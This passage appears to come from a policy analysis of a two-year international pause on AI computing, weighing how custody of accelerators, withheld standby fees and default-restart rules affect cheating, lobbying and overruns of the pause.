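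Taking the accelerators into custody is more practical. A government that broke the seals on a site could have it fully running again in three weeks to three months, but if the example site's accelerators were in a guarded store, a 200-person crew would need about ten months just to reinstall them. In a two-year pause, a crew that started after month 14 could not finish before the planned end, so an early restart would bring much less benefit.

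Payments could also help if governments tied them to compliance. Suppose the owner of the example site is owed the standby fee described earlier, $2.5 billion a year, and the government holds back half until the pause ends. An owner who broke the seals at month six would forfeit about $4.4 billion in fees to gain $10.5 billion in rent. At month 18, the owner would forfeit $3.1 billion to gain $3.0 billion. The fee would deter cheating only near the end, so governments would need seals and heavy fines before then.

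Owners would also have to trust the government to pay. Kydland and Prescott give the example of patents. Once someone has invented a product, a government can benefit the public by cancelling the patent, but inventors who expect this will invent less. A government that already held the accelerators would have a similar reason to stop paying. It could reassure owners by depositing the whole fee with an independent trustee at the start.

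The treaty's first review conference would come at three years, a year after a two-year pause had ended. Monthly reviews would be too frequent, because each one would give lobbyists another chance to push for an early end. A single review at month 12, limited to evidence that the law had listed in advance, would be a reasonable compromise.

### When a temporary pause does not end

If a pause overran, owners could lose most of the rent they would have earned after an on-time restart. In the rent model's middle case, a new accelerator loses 54 percent of its lifetime rent if it sits idle for two years and 84 percent if it sits idle for four. A long overrun would retire today's machines almost permanently, and courts might become more willing to order compensation.

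Someone with a veto over the restart could benefit from delaying it. A country with few advanced chips might want time for its own factories to catch up. Companies renting out small clusters that the pause did not cover could charge high prices while it lasted, and they might lobby their government to block a restart. A body whose approval was needed could also demand a concession in return, as Japanese local governments could before reactors restarted.

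Generous compensation would add to the problem. If governments paid the full $8.7 billion a year, then within the first year the example site's owner would be better off staying idle than running, because rents would keep falling while the fee stayed the same. The $2.5 billion fee would remain below the rent for more than four years.

Officials might delay a restart even if they had nothing to gain from a longer pause. An official who approved a restart would be easy to blame if a disaster followed, while the cost of waiting another month would be spread among thousands of companies and millions of customers. A regulator who sincerely promised to restart at month 24 might therefore prefer to wait when the day came, so time inconsistency could prolong a pause as well as cut it short.

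Unclear conditions for ending a pause would make it easier to defend extending it. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty and suggest that governments might lift its restrictions after researchers had spent years solving problems in controlling AI and agreed on which methods work. They add that leaders might also want to address unemployment and the concentration of power, but they leave the details open. If governments borrowed those conditions for a two-year pause, they would almost certainly not meet them in time.

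There is a serious argument for accepting the risk of an overrun. Scher and colleagues think that even five years might be too short. A catastrophe after an early restart could be irreversible, while an overrun mainly costs money and delays useful technology. The argument is strongest if the danger that caused the pause is still present at month 24, and weaker if the danger has passed but officials cannot agree on how to certify that. Owners and governments would also resist joining a pause they expected to overrun.

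The law could therefore make restarting the default. If the three bodies disagreed at month 24, the machines would come back on, and anyone who wanted a longer pause would have to win a vote. The treaty's 30-day limit on emergency changes could serve as a model. One official could delay the restart for 30 days after a new warning, but a longer extension would need approval from two of the three bodies and a published reason. If the machines were locked remotely, the bodies could sign an authorization at the start of the pause that became valid only at month 24. A trustee would hold it and release it unless two of the bodies objected.

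A staged restart would make the decision to end the pause less frightening. Governments could switch on a tenth of the machines first, watch for problems for a month or two, and then allow more. They could withhold later stages from any country that had broken the rules, which would also make it less tempting to leave the pause in its final months.

Governments would have to decide whether to end the pause before its planned end. A site in cold idle needs about three months to restart, so its owner would need permission by month 21 to be fully running at month 24. If the accelerators were in a guarded store, the crew would have to start work around month 14 to meet the same date. If governments waited until the last day to decide, the pause would overrun even if everyone agreed to end it.
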